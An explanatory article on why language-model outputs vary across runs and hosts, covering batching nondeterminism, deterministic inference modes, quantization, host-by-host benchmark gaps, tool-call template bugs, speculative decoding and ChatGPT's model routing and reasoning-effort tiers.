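Two different texts can still reach the same answer, so scores vary less than wording does. Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs reached 15 percentage points on some tasks. They also calculated a range by taking the worst or the best of the ten answers to each question separately. For Mixtral-8x7B in college mathematics, that range was 3 to 75 percent, though no actual run scored that low or that high. Shorter answers were more stable in every model. The researchers could not see the vendors' servers, so they could only speculate about the cause, and some of the spread may come from other differences between machines.

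The most quoted figure from Yuan and colleagues also needs care because it comes from a test with only 30 problems. On that test, the AIME'24 mathematics competition, the small DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about three problems. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1 point. The length of its answers was less stable, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the set-ups for a given AIME problem. The researchers recommend several sampled runs with error bars, or FP32 if a tester can do only one greedy run.

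In a 2026 experiment that better isolates the effect of traffic, Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, another open-source inference engine. The model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems, or 2.5 percent. If a developer runs two prompts once each on such a test, a difference of a few questions is therefore weak evidence that one prompt is better.

Batching can also change whether a model refuses, though this seems to be rare. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports that batch conditions changed the automatic label on 0.51 percent of safety tests and 0.14 percent of capability tests. A closer check of 63 candidate cases confirmed only 17 as real changes in behaviour, implying an overall rate of about 0.16 percent. An extension to 15 models found no general tendency for safety behaviour to be more fragile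 than capability. In a rerun of 55 candidates, standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the label changes and its batch-invariant mode reproduced none, which is good evidence that batching caused those 22.

### Do mixture-of-experts models vary more?

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and part of the model sends each token to a few of them. This design creates two more ways for other people's traffic to affect an answer, and the evidence for them differs.

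One possible cause is that different users' tokens compete for places in a mixture-of-experts model. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process, and *OpenMoE* (2024) describes how later tokens are dropped once earlier ones have filled an expert. If several users' tokens counted towards the same limit, one user's text could displace another's, which would disturb the answer far more than rounding does. There is little sign of this in current systems. Newer designs can avoid the limit, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) does with "dropless" routing. In the Feynman experiment, batch-invariant arithmetic alone made all 1,000 texts identical, even though Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts. Vendors of closed models mostly don't publish how they handle routing, so outsiders can't rule out this cause for those models.

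Answers can also change when two experts in a mixture-of-experts model are nearly tied, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, whose output may differ substantially. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes how this can amplify small numerical differences. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) studied training rather than serving. It found that near-tied choices flip under the smallest rounding difference, and that a comparable model without experts was far more stable.

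The results from Atil and colleagues are compatible with amplification. Mixtral, the only one of their five models publicly known to use experts, had the least consistent answers on seven of the eight tasks when the prompt included worked examples. But Mixtral also differs from the others in size, training and accuracy, so the comparison is weak. The problem also occurs without experts. Llama-3-70B has none, and it also didn't produce the same text in all ten runs for any of the college mathematics questions.

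### What a seed fixes

Reusing a seed makes the engine repeat the same sequence of random draws, which helps reproduce answers at ordinary temperatures but not at temperature zero, where the engine makes no random draws.

Even at higher temperatures, fixing the seed doesn't prevent rounding differences from changing the answer. In the earlier example about the sky, "clear" had a probability of 0.6652 at temperature 1. A simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "clear" if the number is below 0.6652. If the seed produces 0.6651, the sampler picks "clear", but if a different batch has lowered the probability to 0.6650, the same draw gives "blue".

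Vendors therefore promise only limited reproducibility. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes its seed as a best effort. OpenAI paired its seed with a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration of its servers. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the fingerprint and the other settings all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. OpenAI's current API reference, *Create chat completion*, now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, so new software should not rely on them.

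### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

People who run an open model themselves have better options. vLLM does not guarantee repeatable results by default, for the sake of speed, but an operator can switch on its batch-invariant mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as beta. With a seed, this mode also makes results repeatable at temperatures above zero. The developers have tested it on various models, including several mixtures of experts.

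SGLang has a similar mode, also off by default. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a seed in a request works without the mode, but only the mode adds the batch-invariant operations. The mode also sets a default seed of 42, so a user who repeats a prompt at temperature 1 without choosing a seed should get the same answer again.

Independent tests show that these modes work well for some models and poorly for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference more broadly than batch invariance. For a fixed model, configuration, prompt and sampler state, every run must produce exactly the same logits, however the engine divides the prompt, reuses its cache or groups requests. The paper compares complete sets of logits for two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly when both engines used FlashAttention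 3 for attention.

| What varied | Llama, vLLM default | Llama, vLLM batch-invariant | Gemma, vLLM batch-invariant | Gemma, SGLang deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| How the engine split the prompt | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Reading text as prompt or generating it | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
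| Reuse of cached text | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

SGLang's mode also matched every comparison for Llama with this attention software, but with Triton, another option, it matched only 3 of 384 in the third test. A mismatch in the logits need not change the text, since most tokens are not near-ties. Gemma 3 is also missing from vLLM's list of tested models. Qin and colleagues describe the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs. An operator should still check the exact combination of model and software before relying on either mode.

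The slowdown from deterministic modes varies just as widely. When SGLang's mode appeared, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent. In 2026, Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns with models spread over four GPUs. SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as the default, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Their own system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the values that decide which one runs, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead, which added 5 to 7 percent in tests with batches of four. The results for Detent and BlockLock come from their own developers, but if they hold up in ordinary use, hosts will have less reason to leave determinism off for the sake of speed.

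vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Two companies could therefore return different texts for the same prompt even if both had turned on the reproducibility mode and it worked perfectly.

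## Do the same weights behave alike on every host?

The same weights behave alike on most hosts, but about a quarter of the hosts in one large 2026 comparison did measurably worse than the weights allow. Any company can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and sell access to it. The same weights therefore run in many serving stacks, which makes such comparisons possible. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025.

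The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own machines and compares each host's scores with its own. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 endpoints, each of which is one host's service for one model. The index gives equal weight to tool calling, hard academic questions, and recall from documents of about 100,000 tokens. A score of 100 means the endpoint matches the firm's own run.

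| Model | Endpoints | Clearly below reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

Of the 103 endpoints, 24 were clearly below the reference, whereas chance alone would put only two or three there. But the margin of error averages about 4 points, so the index can miss smaller losses.

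### Limits on length and reasoning

The worst scores mostly came from answers that stopped too early. On one host that capped output at 16,384 tokens, GLM-5.3 got 7.6 percent of the academic questions right, against 63.6 percent for the reference. The model was often still reasoning when it reached the cap. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the score was 24.8 percent. Someone asking short questions would probably never notice either limit.

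Other hosts had no such cutoff, but the model reasoned less on them at the same requested setting. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints produced about 30 percent fewer reasoning tokens than the reference and scored about 7 points lower on the academic questions.

Similarly, a host with a short context window can handle a brief chat as well as any other but fail completely on a long contract. Li and colleagues found that context windows, speed and error handling varied much more between hosts than listed prices, which for popular models were mostly within 5 percent of the official price. Some hosts returned a success code with an empty body when a request had failed. The researchers work on a service that routes requests between hosts, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ. They did not test the quality of the answers.

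### What quantization does to the weights

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit scheme divides a group of weights by a common scale, rounds each result to a whole number from −7 to 7, and multiplies by the scale again when the model runs. Suppose a group contains four weights:

0.70, 0.31, −0.12, 0.04

With a scale of 0.10, these round to 7, 3, −1 and 0, so the model now uses

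0.70, 0.30, −0.10, 0.00

If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weighted sum changes from 1.12 to 1.00. An 8-bit scheme with whole numbers from −127 to 127 would make the largest possible rounding error about 18 times smaller.

One unusually large weight can reduce the precision of every other weight in its group. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0 and the other three weights would round to zero. Practical formats therefore use small groups, such as the 32 weights per group in Kimi K3. They also store sensitive parts of the model in more bits. The hosting company Umans explains in *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* that a "4-bit" model is really mostly 4-bit. In the version of GLM-5.2 it tested, attention and the router that chooses experts stay at higher precision.

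Hosts can also quantize the key-value cache. This saves the most memory in long conversations, where rounding errors can also affect the most tokens.

Quantization can save a lot of memory. Umans estimates that its 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up about 420 gigabytes, down from 744 at 8 bits, which leaves more room for customers' caches. Whether quantization also makes the service cheaper to run depends on the chip. On Nvidia's B300, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · B300 · Precision comparison* puts the cost per million tokens at $1.11 with 4-bit numbers and $2.67 with 8-bit ones, at the same speed for each user. On AMD's MI355X, the 8-bit version is cheaper. In one comparison at equal speed, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · MI355X · Precision comparison* gives $0.79 for 4-bit and $0.51 for 8-bit.

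A host that serves a model at 4-bit precision has not necessarily altered it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a model whose official release is already 4-bit. A fair comparison uses the developer's recommended precision as the baseline.

### Equal scores can hide changed answers

A quantized model can keep its average score while many individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared 16-bit models with quantized copies on seven sets of questions in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. Of the six quantization methods, only the one that kept 8-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate values caused almost no flips.

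The gains nearly match the losses, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers, because models choose wrong answers by smaller margins. In Llama2-70b, the gap between the probabilities of the top two options averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more often. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 percent of the model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

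Suppose that model had 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. It would lose 30 of the right answers and change about 53 of the wrong ones. If half of those 53 became correct, the score would fall by less than half a percentage point, even though about 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues tested models that are now old, but later work shows the same pattern. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, found that 4-bit quantization flipped 265 of 9,000 answers about images, with almost no change in accuracy. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured changes in single tokens across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets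 of probabilities. If quantization changed the probabilities of "clear", "blue" and "grey" from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09, the total variation would be 0.02. An average of 0.02 over a text would mean that the top choice changed at roughly two tokens in a hundred.

Flips matter most to a developer who has tested an application on one host and then moves to another. The new host may be just as accurate overall and still fail on cases that used to work.

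### Long documents, refusals and languages

Current 4-bit hosting seems to work well on long documents. All three 4-bit endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash were statistically in line with the 8-bit reference on the overall index, a third of which is long-document recall. One 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open was also in line with its 16-bit reference. A small loss is still possible, given so few endpoints and a margin of several points.

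The effect on refusals is less certain. Larsen's repeated tests suggest that borderline refusals are close calls, so quantization probably turns some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. But Dutta and colleagues measured flips on questions with correct answers, and Artificial Analysis' index does not measure refusals or compare languages. A host's version of the model could match the reference on that index and still refuse more often or write worse Swahili. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that results from security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between set-ups, which is a reason to repeat such tests on the host a product will use.

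### How a chat template broke tool calls

Small mistakes in the text around a message can do more damage than rounding. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests. This set-up produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service.

The engineer found three faults:

1. The prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. For security, vLLM passed on only those template options that the model's files explicitly declared, and this one was undeclared. The model therefore tended to continue the conversation as plain text when it should have called a tool.
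2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, which Kimi's template didn't expect. The template copied the list's computer code into the prompt.
3. vLLM's parser, the code that turns the model's text into a structured tool call, expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser failed and threw away a usable call.

Moonshot corrected its template files, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. Valid calls then rose to about 1,000. Of the 1,325 calls the model now attempted, 318 still failed, some of them for tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents that with a component called the Enforcer, which masks tokens that would name an unavailable tool. The service also rewrites old identifiers into the expected format before the model reads them. Part of the official service's perfect record therefore comes from software that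 was not in the download.

### The Kimi vendor verifier

Moonshot turned this kind of test into a public comparison of hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures two things. The first is whether the model calls a tool when the official service does. If P is the share of the host's calls that match an official call, and R is the share of official calls that the host also makes, the score is

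F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The second is the share of calls that fit the required format. These are the format results for some of the hosts and engines tested in November 2025:

| Host or engine | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
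| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host's result on one model is a poor predictor of its result on another. Several hosts scored close to plain vLLM and SGLang on K2 0905, which suggests they ran those engines without adding a mask of their own.

Valid calls can still come at the wrong time. Groq's calls for K2 0905 all had the right format, but its F1 score was 69.5 percent. Nebius scored 50.6 percent and made 644 calls, compared with 1,274 from the official service. The model samples its answers at random, so even repeated runs on Moonshot's own service averaged only 84 percent when compared with each other. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80 percent.

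Moonshot sells access to the same models, which gives it a reason to publicize rivals' failures. The format results are hard to dispute, though, because a tool call either fits the format or doesn't. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't use Moonshot's service as its standard, found similar faults in 2026. Two hosts of Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs as numbers when the tool required text, and scored about 50 percent on tool calling, compared with 59 percent for the reference. They scored within 2 points of the reference on the other two tests.

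### gpt-oss in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and within days Artificial Analysis found large gaps in its performance between hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports the results from 32 runs of a mathematics competition on each host. The model's median score was 93.3 percent on six hosts, 83.3 percent on Amazon, 80.0 percent on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 percent on CompactifAI.

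Azure's low score came from a bug. A Microsoft employee explained that an old version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning setting, so the model used medium effort when customers asked for high. Microsoft fixed it, and Azure soon scored 93.3 percent as well. CompactifAI, by contrast, openly sold heavily compressed models as a faster and cheaper product. It also advertised that they kept their original accuracy, which seems inconsistent with its score of 36.7 percent.

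The ranking of hosts had changed by late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts Amazon at 104 percent of the reference, Azure at 97, Together (which shared first place in 2025) at 81, and Google Vertex at 78. The newer index includes tool calling and long documents, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that some gpt-oss hosts scored 22 percent on tool calling, against 37 percent for the reference.

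### Does the advertised precision predict quality?

The same model can score differently from host to host, though median scores differed only slightly between 4-bit and 8-bit hosts in one comparison. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, collected OpenRouter's scores for companies hosting DeepSeek V4 Flash, along with the precision each one declared. On a set of difficult science questions, the median works out to 87.9 percent for the five 4-bit hosts and 89.0 percent for the eleven 8-bit hosts. On tool calling, the medians were 74.1 and 75.4 percent. The best and worst hosts differed by about 20 points on each test, and the three lowest science scores came from a 4-bit host, an 8-bit host and one that did not declare its precision.

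Moustafa also sent three simple images to two vision models on each of their hosts. MiniMax M3 replied on two hosts that there was no image, and Qwen3.5 called a red square blue on one host but identified the color correctly on four others. Three images are too few to rank hosts but enough to show that an input never reached the model.

Hosts also use different chips and kernels, which, like batch size, can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. A company that runs one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, has to manage these differences within its own service.

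### Speculative decoding

Many engines save time by letting a small, fast model guess what a large one will write. This is speculative decoding. The engine repeats these steps:

1. The small model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model reads the whole draft in one pass and calculates its own probabilities at every position. This takes much less time than generating the tokens one by one.
3. The engine checks the draft from left to right. If the large model gives token x a probability of p(x) and the small model gave it q(x), the engine accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
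4. At the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model had underrated, in proportion to p(x) − q(x).
5. If the engine accepts the whole draft, it takes one extra token from the large model's pass.

For the sky example, let the two models have these probabilities:

| Token | Large model, p | Small model, q | Chance of accepting it | Drafted and accepted |
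|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "blue" | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| "grey" | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The engine accepts 83 percent of drafts. In the other 17 percent it always outputs "clear", the only token to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. "Clear" therefore appears with probability 0.50 + 0.17, or 0.67, and all three tokens appear with exactly the large model's probabilities.

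The same holds for any two models. Accepted drafts contribute min(p(x), q(x)) to the probability of x, and replacements contribute the difference between that and p(x), so the total is p(x). A poor small model therefore reduces speed but not quality. Felicio, citing earlier work, notes that the acceptance rate equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models. A host can draft with a quantized copy of the large model, getting some of the speed of quantization without its effect on the answers.

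With greedy decoding, the engine accepts a proposed token only if it is the large model's top choice. The text should then match ordinary greedy decoding, except where checking several tokens at once changes the rounding enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

Approximate versions accept more drafts by relaxing the rule. Suppose an engine accepted any token the large model gave a probability of at least 0.2. It would accept "blue" every time the small model proposed it, and the word would appear at least 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the large model alone. The output would become more like the small model's. A user can't see which rule a host applies. Artificial Analysis appears to regard the exact version as harmless, since its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists speculative decoding in the reference set-up for GLM-5.3.

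### Errors, price tiers and certification

Hosts can fairly argue that many of these failures were not deliberate cost-cutting. Azure's problem was outdated software, and Kimi's was partly in the files Moonshot itself published. New models often arrive with new templates and tool formats, which hosts have to support quickly. Still, all 22 hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the reference, so consistent hosting is possible.

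Quantization can also be a legitimate cheaper option if customers know about it. OpenRouter lets developers filter hosts by declared precision, but 10 of the 27 DeepSeek V4 Flash hosts in Moustafa's list, including DeepSeek itself, declared none. Even honest hosts can disagree about what is acceptable. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit GLM-5.2 lost at most 0.81 points on any benchmark it tested, but Umans told its users that it had been sceptical before trying the 4-bit version and had concluded that it was "not worth serving". *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, which cites Nvidia's figure, argues that the discount can disappear when cost is counted per answer.

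Model makers now give hosts ways to check that they are running a model correctly. OpenAI added a compatibility test for gpt-oss that covers tool calling. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader verifier, released with Kimi K2.6. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the required decoding settings, because Moonshot had traced many complaints about low scores to wrong settings. It then tests images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can expose cache faults that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find errors before customers do, and says it will keep a public leaderboard.

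A pass applies only to the host's setup on the day of the test. Moonshot's full check took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers are likely to repeat it whenever a host updates its software.

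## Who decides which model answers and how long it thinks?

In a chat app, the vendor decides which model answers through its subscription plans and sometimes a router. The user can usually choose how long the model thinks. ChatGPT started using a router in August 2025, but OpenAI no longer uses one to judge how difficult a request is on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

### How a router chooses

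Most routers have to choose before any model has answered. They convert the question into a list of numbers that represents its topic and wording, then use records of past questions to estimate how likely each model is to get this one right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe a common way to weigh that estimate against cost. The router gives each model a score and picks the highest:

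U = (1 − λ)p − λc

Here p is the estimated chance of a correct answer, c is the model's cost on a common scale, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the operator sets. At 0 the router ignores cost, and at 1 it ignores quality.

Suppose a small model costs 0.1, a large one costs 1, and λ is 0.1. On an easy question, the router estimates a 96 percent chance of success for the small model and 98 percent for the large one. It picks the small model, which scores 0.85 against 0.78. On a hard question, the estimates are 50 and 90 percent, and the router picks the large model, which scores 0.71 against 0.44. If the operator raises λ to 0.4, the router sends the hard question to the small model too, because it now scores 0.26 against 0.14. An operator can therefore move traffic to a cheaper model by changing one number that users never see.

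Some routers sort requests into preset categories, such as mathematics or code, and others learn from people's preferences between answers. A cascade asks the small model first and passes the question to a larger one only if a separate scorer finds the answer inadequate. The scorer's task is easier than a router's because it has an answer to judge, but hard questions incur the cost and delay of both models.

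### An example with two models

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions. Its small model costs 0.1 cents per question, takes 2 seconds and gets 700 right. Its large model costs 1 cent, takes 20 seconds and gets the same 700 right plus another 200. Neither model can answer the last 100. A perfect router would send the large model only the 200 questions that need it.

A real router makes mistakes. If 200 of 1,000 questions need the large model and the router misjudges 20 percent of each group, it sends 40 of those 200 to the small model and 160 of the other 800 to the large one.

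| Policy | Right answers | Total cost | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 700 | $1.00 | 2.0 seconds |
| Large model only | 900 | $10.00 | 20.0 seconds |
| Perfect router | 900 | $2.80 | 5.6 seconds |
| Router with 20% errors | 860 | $3.88 | 7.8 seconds |
| Random choice, same share to each model | 764 | $3.88 | 7.8 seconds |

Even with these errors, using the router costs 61 percent less than sending every question to the large model, and accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. Users get wrong answers to the 40 questions that the router sent to the small model but the large model would have got right. The 160 questions sent to the large model unnecessarily cost the vendor an extra $1.44 and make the users who asked them wait longer.

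### How well routers work

Early research reported large savings. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a cascade called FrugalGPT matched GPT-4's accuracy on one task at a fifth of the cost. Hybrid LLM, a 2024 system that predicted how difficult each question was, sent 40 percent of questions to the smaller of two models. An automatic measure of text quality did not fall when the two models were close in size, and fell by 2.9 percent when they were less similar.

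The gains look smaller in newer tests that give many routers the same questions. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that chose among 13 leading models of 2025. The best routers either beat the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model, by up to 4 percent or matched it at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. Several did worse than sending every question to GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7 percent less accurate, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the difference can't be attributed to its routing method alone.

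The same benchmark also has a pool of 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| The best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| The best router | 71.94 |
| The best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A model that got the question right, whenever there was one | 91.64 |

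The best router nearly matches a policy of using one model for mathematics, another for code and so on. It seems to have learned which subjects suit which model, but not which individual questions a model will get wrong.

*The Routing Plateau* reaches a similar conclusion from 21 routing methods and five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the best set-ups were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. A very simple method, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, came second overall. Training on about ten times as much data, with larger text encoders and more fine-tuning, raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points.

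Part of that gap could be luck, because a "perfect" router gets credit whenever any model happens to guess right. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by sampling ten answers from each model and using the majority result, and about 93 percent of the gap remained. Questions that few models could answer, where a router would be most useful, made up 14 percent of that benchmark but accounted for 65 percent of the gap.

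Real routers also make the two kinds of error at different rates. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tested the choice between procedures that use less or more computation to solve reasoning problems. A simple rule chose a procedure that used too little computation for 27.4 percent of the problems and one that used too much for 12.5 percent. When the model gpt-oss-120b chose instead, it picked too little for 18.0 percent and too much for 33.3 percent. The model's choices solved 73.8 percent of the problems, compared with 65.0 percent for the rule's, but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

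A router may also react to wording that doesn't affect a question's difficulty. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a router picks the same model after a paraphrase or a typo. If rephrasing a question changes which model responds, the user may get a better or worse answer even when the new wording is just as clear.

### The GPT-5 router and its rollback

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as "a single auto-switching system", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI confirmed that the name covered several models, with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). The router was meant to replace a crowded menu, but paying users could still select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking.

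Many regular users disliked the change, and some complained that the new ChatGPT had less personality. Five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and put the older GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. The complaints therefore mixed two issues, the automatic choice and the loss of a familiar model.

The router got more people to use reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published shortly after the launch. Reasoning use rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan.

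On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice", and told the magazine WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source told WIRED that automatic switching had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning could take minutes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that OpenAI was relying on most free users to accept the cheapest option.

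These explanations are compatible, since slow answers can drive users away and also cost more to produce. The claim about daily use rests on one anonymous source, and OpenAI published no figures separating the effect of delay from that of cost. "Choice" is the weakest explanation, because free users could already ask for reasoning and the change mainly altered the default.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, until OpenAI retired it on 14 September 2026, except for switches made for safety reasons. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking time automatically.

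### What ChatGPT users get now

ChatGPT now has a scale of thinking levels, and the subscription determines how far up it a user can go. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes this arrangement:

| Plan | Thinking levels | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Instant, plus a "Think" button | Luna |
| Plus | Instant, Medium, High | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.2 as it becomes available |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | The same, plus Extra High and Pro | As for Plus, but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level |

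OpenAI's documents conflict on which Luna model free users get. The release notes for 7 October 2026 list GPT-6 Luna, but the later help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

The model selected by the menu option "Latest" also varies. For users whose menu includes GPT-6.2, it selects that model at every level from Instant to Extra High. In older menus, it moves to GPT-6. A user who explicitly selects GPT-5.6 Sol stays on that model.

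### Smaller models after a limit

A user can also get a different model by sending too many messages. In mid-2026, Plus and Go users could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which ChatGPT switched them to a "mini" version until the limit reset, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. The switch did not depend on the question's difficulty, so a long session could move to a weaker model just as the task became more complicated.

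The fallback model did not appear in the menu, so users could not select it to check whether it explained a drop in quality. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the fallback model, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini without changing the main model.

Free and Go users now have unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, but they start with Luna, which OpenAI describes as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Limits still apply to the more expensive options. When $200 Pro plan subscribers use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium, which changes both the weights and the amount of thinking. Users who reach a limit on the ordinary thinking levels "may continue with another available model".

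Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has handled limits more openly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a feature from November 2025 that offered users a smaller model once they had used 90 percent of their five-hour allowance. They could decline and save the rest for work that needed the stronger model.

### How effort changes score, cost and length

Adjusting reasoning effort has partly replaced switching between models. Since August 2026, OpenAI's Plus and Pro users have received both instant answers and slower, more considered ones from the same model. OpenAI said that moving to a higher effort level should feel like giving the model extra time, without the change of tone that came with a different model.

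At a higher effort setting, the same weights usually produce more reasoning tokens before the answer. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and the vendor charges $10 per million output tokens, including reasoning. A 400-token answer with no reasoning takes 4 seconds and costs 0.4 cents. If the model writes 8,000 reasoning tokens first, an answer of the same length takes 84 seconds and costs 8.4 cents, 21 times as much.

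The Azure bug described earlier suggests how much effort can change a score. gpt-oss-120b scored about 13 points lower in a mathematics competition at medium effort than at high effort. The repair may have included other software changes, so effort may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is more than three times the 4 percent that the best routers in *LLMRouterBench* gained over GPT-5.

Limiting the length of reasoning can hurt performance even more, as it did on the host that cut GLM-5.3 off before it could answer. But that case overstates the effect of low effort, because a model at low effort normally still finishes its answer. A closer comparison is the two GLM-5.3 Flash services that reasoned less than the reference and lost about 7 points.

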